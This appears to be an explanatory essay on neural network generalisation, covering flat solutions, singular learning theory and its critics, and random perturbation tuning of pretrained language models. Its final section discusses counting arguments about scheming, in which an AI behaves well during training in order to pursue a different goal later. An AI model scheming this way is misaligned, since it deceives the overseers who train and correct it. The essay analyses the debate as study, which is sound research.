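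For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower λ̂ and better test accuracy. Training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not be used to distinguish these networks. The results support a link between flat solutions and generalisation on a fixed dataset, but they also show that the optimiser's settings affect which solutions training reaches. The architecture and data were the same throughout, so the volume of fitting solutions can't explain the differences without an account of how training selects among those solutions.

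### The objection that λ does not explain generalisation

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A low λ shows that a function is easy to specify precisely in a particular model's weight space, but not that the function is simple in any other sense or that it suits real data.

Skalse's example is a 15-weight model that computes polynomials. The x⁴ coefficient is a single weight, the x³ coefficient is a product of two, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. Both x⁴ and the constant function 1 fit the single data point (1, 1). The constant function is simpler, but more weights can vary freely around x⁴, and Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lower λ.

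If we measure λ against each function in turn, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. The earlier conclusion is therefore not quite right, but x⁴ still has more volume at low thresholds because the power of the logarithmic factor is 10 for x⁴ and 6 for the constant.

In the two-weight model f(x) = a³ + bx, λ differs between functions. Around the function x, where a = 0 and b = 1, the loss grows like a⁶ + (b − 1)², so λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. Around the constant 1, the loss is quadratic in both directions, so λ = 1. The lower λ favours the function x over the constant. Changing the model to a + b³x reverses this preference. Both models can compute the same set of functions, so the preference comes entirely from how the weights encode them.

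In the comments on the post, Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more weights than data can generalise at all, which Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, which Murfet agrees the theory does not yet explain. Skalse agreed that this stated the criticism accurately.

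Murfet still sees progress on the second question, because the theory reduces it to a question about measurable quantities. For one network drawn from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is roughly

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is about the lowest loss available and ν is a second property of the model, called the singular fluctuation. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, λ = N/2 would contribute 10 to the loss, while uniform guessing among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. If λ were 500, it would contribute 0.01. One would then have to explain why λ, ν and L₀ are small for real networks on real tasks.

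Other commenters objected that the polynomial model is unlike a neural network. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces joined at bends. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them disappears, and the weights that set its position can change without affecting any output. Simpler functions can therefore have more free directions. Another comment described a similar effect when a wider network learns from data generated by a narrow one, as in the guarantees for narrow teachers.

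Skalse agrees that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but points out that this is an additional fact about their architecture. Skalse, who worked with Mingard on comparing SGD with Bayesian sampling, prefers to explain generalisation by the simplicity bias of random networks and the similarity between SGD and random sampling. The evidence from Peleg and Hein and from the binary perceptron casts doubt on whether that similarity holds in general.

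They also disagree about how well a theory for very large datasets applies to the amounts of data that networks actually use. Murfet regards this as an empirical question and reports that the formula for the posterior has worked well in small experiments.

### Random guessing around pretrained weights

In March 2026, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, reported that random guessing can improve large language models that have already gone through pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They start from the pretrained weights θ and add independent Gaussian noise to all of them. For a task on which a model with weights w has score s(w), they define the density of improvements as

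δ(m) = P[s(θ + noise) ≥ s(θ) + m],

the probability that a random change raises the score by at least m.

They measured this on Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The density rose with model size for several values of m. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the share of 500 random changes that matched or beat the original score rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

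Part of this increase could mean that larger models tolerate noise better. If a change had no real effect, random variation in the answers would still make the changed model match or beat the original score about half the time. Larger improvements are stronger evidence, and they also became more common with model size. But most of the improved models were specialists, and changes that helped on one task often hurt on another.

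Gan and Isola turned the guesses into a tuning method:

1. Make 5,000 randomly changed copies of the model, using three noise levels.
2. Score each copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50 copies.
4. Let them vote on the answer to each new question.

They compared this with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that use gradients, and with evolution strategies, which repeatedly try random changes to the weights and move them in the directions that score well. All the methods used about the same amount of training computation. The tasks also included programming, ordering the sentences of a story and classifying chemical reactions.

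| Model and task | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | Random guessing with 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 39.9% | 43.2% | 48.4% | 42.6% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1% | 14.8% | 13.0% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, chemistry | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 45.2% | 43.0% |
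| OLMo 3 7B base, programming | 29.1% | 57.9% | 58.5% | 61.8% | 40.5% |

The other methods in the table gave only one answer per question, so voting gave random guessing an advantage. When evolution strategies also used 50 votes, they scored 61.2% and 87.9% on the two GSM8K tasks, better than random guessing, but 75.6% on Countdown with OLMo, which was still worse. A single randomly changed model did much worse than the group of 50. Gan and Isola recovered most of the group's advantage in one model by training it on the group's answers. This raised the 3-billion-weight Qwen model's GSM8K score from 79.8% to 84.3%.

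Some of the improvement came from better formatting. For the same model and task, 19.0% of the test questions became correct only because the answer was now in the required format, while 12.3% went from a wrong answer to a right one.

These experiments measure the neighbourhood that pretraining reached. They don't show whether volume explains how pretraining reached it, because the volume of good settings within that region doesn't determine the region's share of the whole prior. Random guessing from untrained weights scored close to zero at every model size, so gradient descent had to find the region first. Random guessing also failed on a small pretrained model with 0.1 billion weights.

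The experiments support something like claim (a) on a local scale. Near the weights of a large pretrained model, random changes that do well on 200 examples also tend to do well on new questions, so the choice of tuning method matters less than it would when training from scratch. A small experiment by Gan and Isola, who trained a network to continue simple curves, suggests that varied pretraining data are important. Useful changes were common near the network's weights after pretraining on many kinds of curve, but not without pretraining. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted lines almost perfectly, so random changes could not help.

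### Counting goals and counting functions

The difference between counting functions and measuring volume also matters in a dispute about scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument that many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer. He gives more weight to a looser argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer.

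In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that similar reasoning would predict that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those problems, and almost all fail on other sums, but trained networks generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat every possible function or goal as equally likely.

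Evan Hubinger, a researcher who has argued that deceptive AI is likely, answered that one should count weight settings instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this count is compatible with generalisation. He says the arguments for deception worth defending were always based on counting weight settings.

This answers the comparison with addition, but it doesn't show that schemers fill more volume than other networks that do well in training. Nobody has measured either volume. Even if schemers did fill more, a prediction about trained AIs would also depend on claim (c), that training selects solutions roughly in proportion to their volume.
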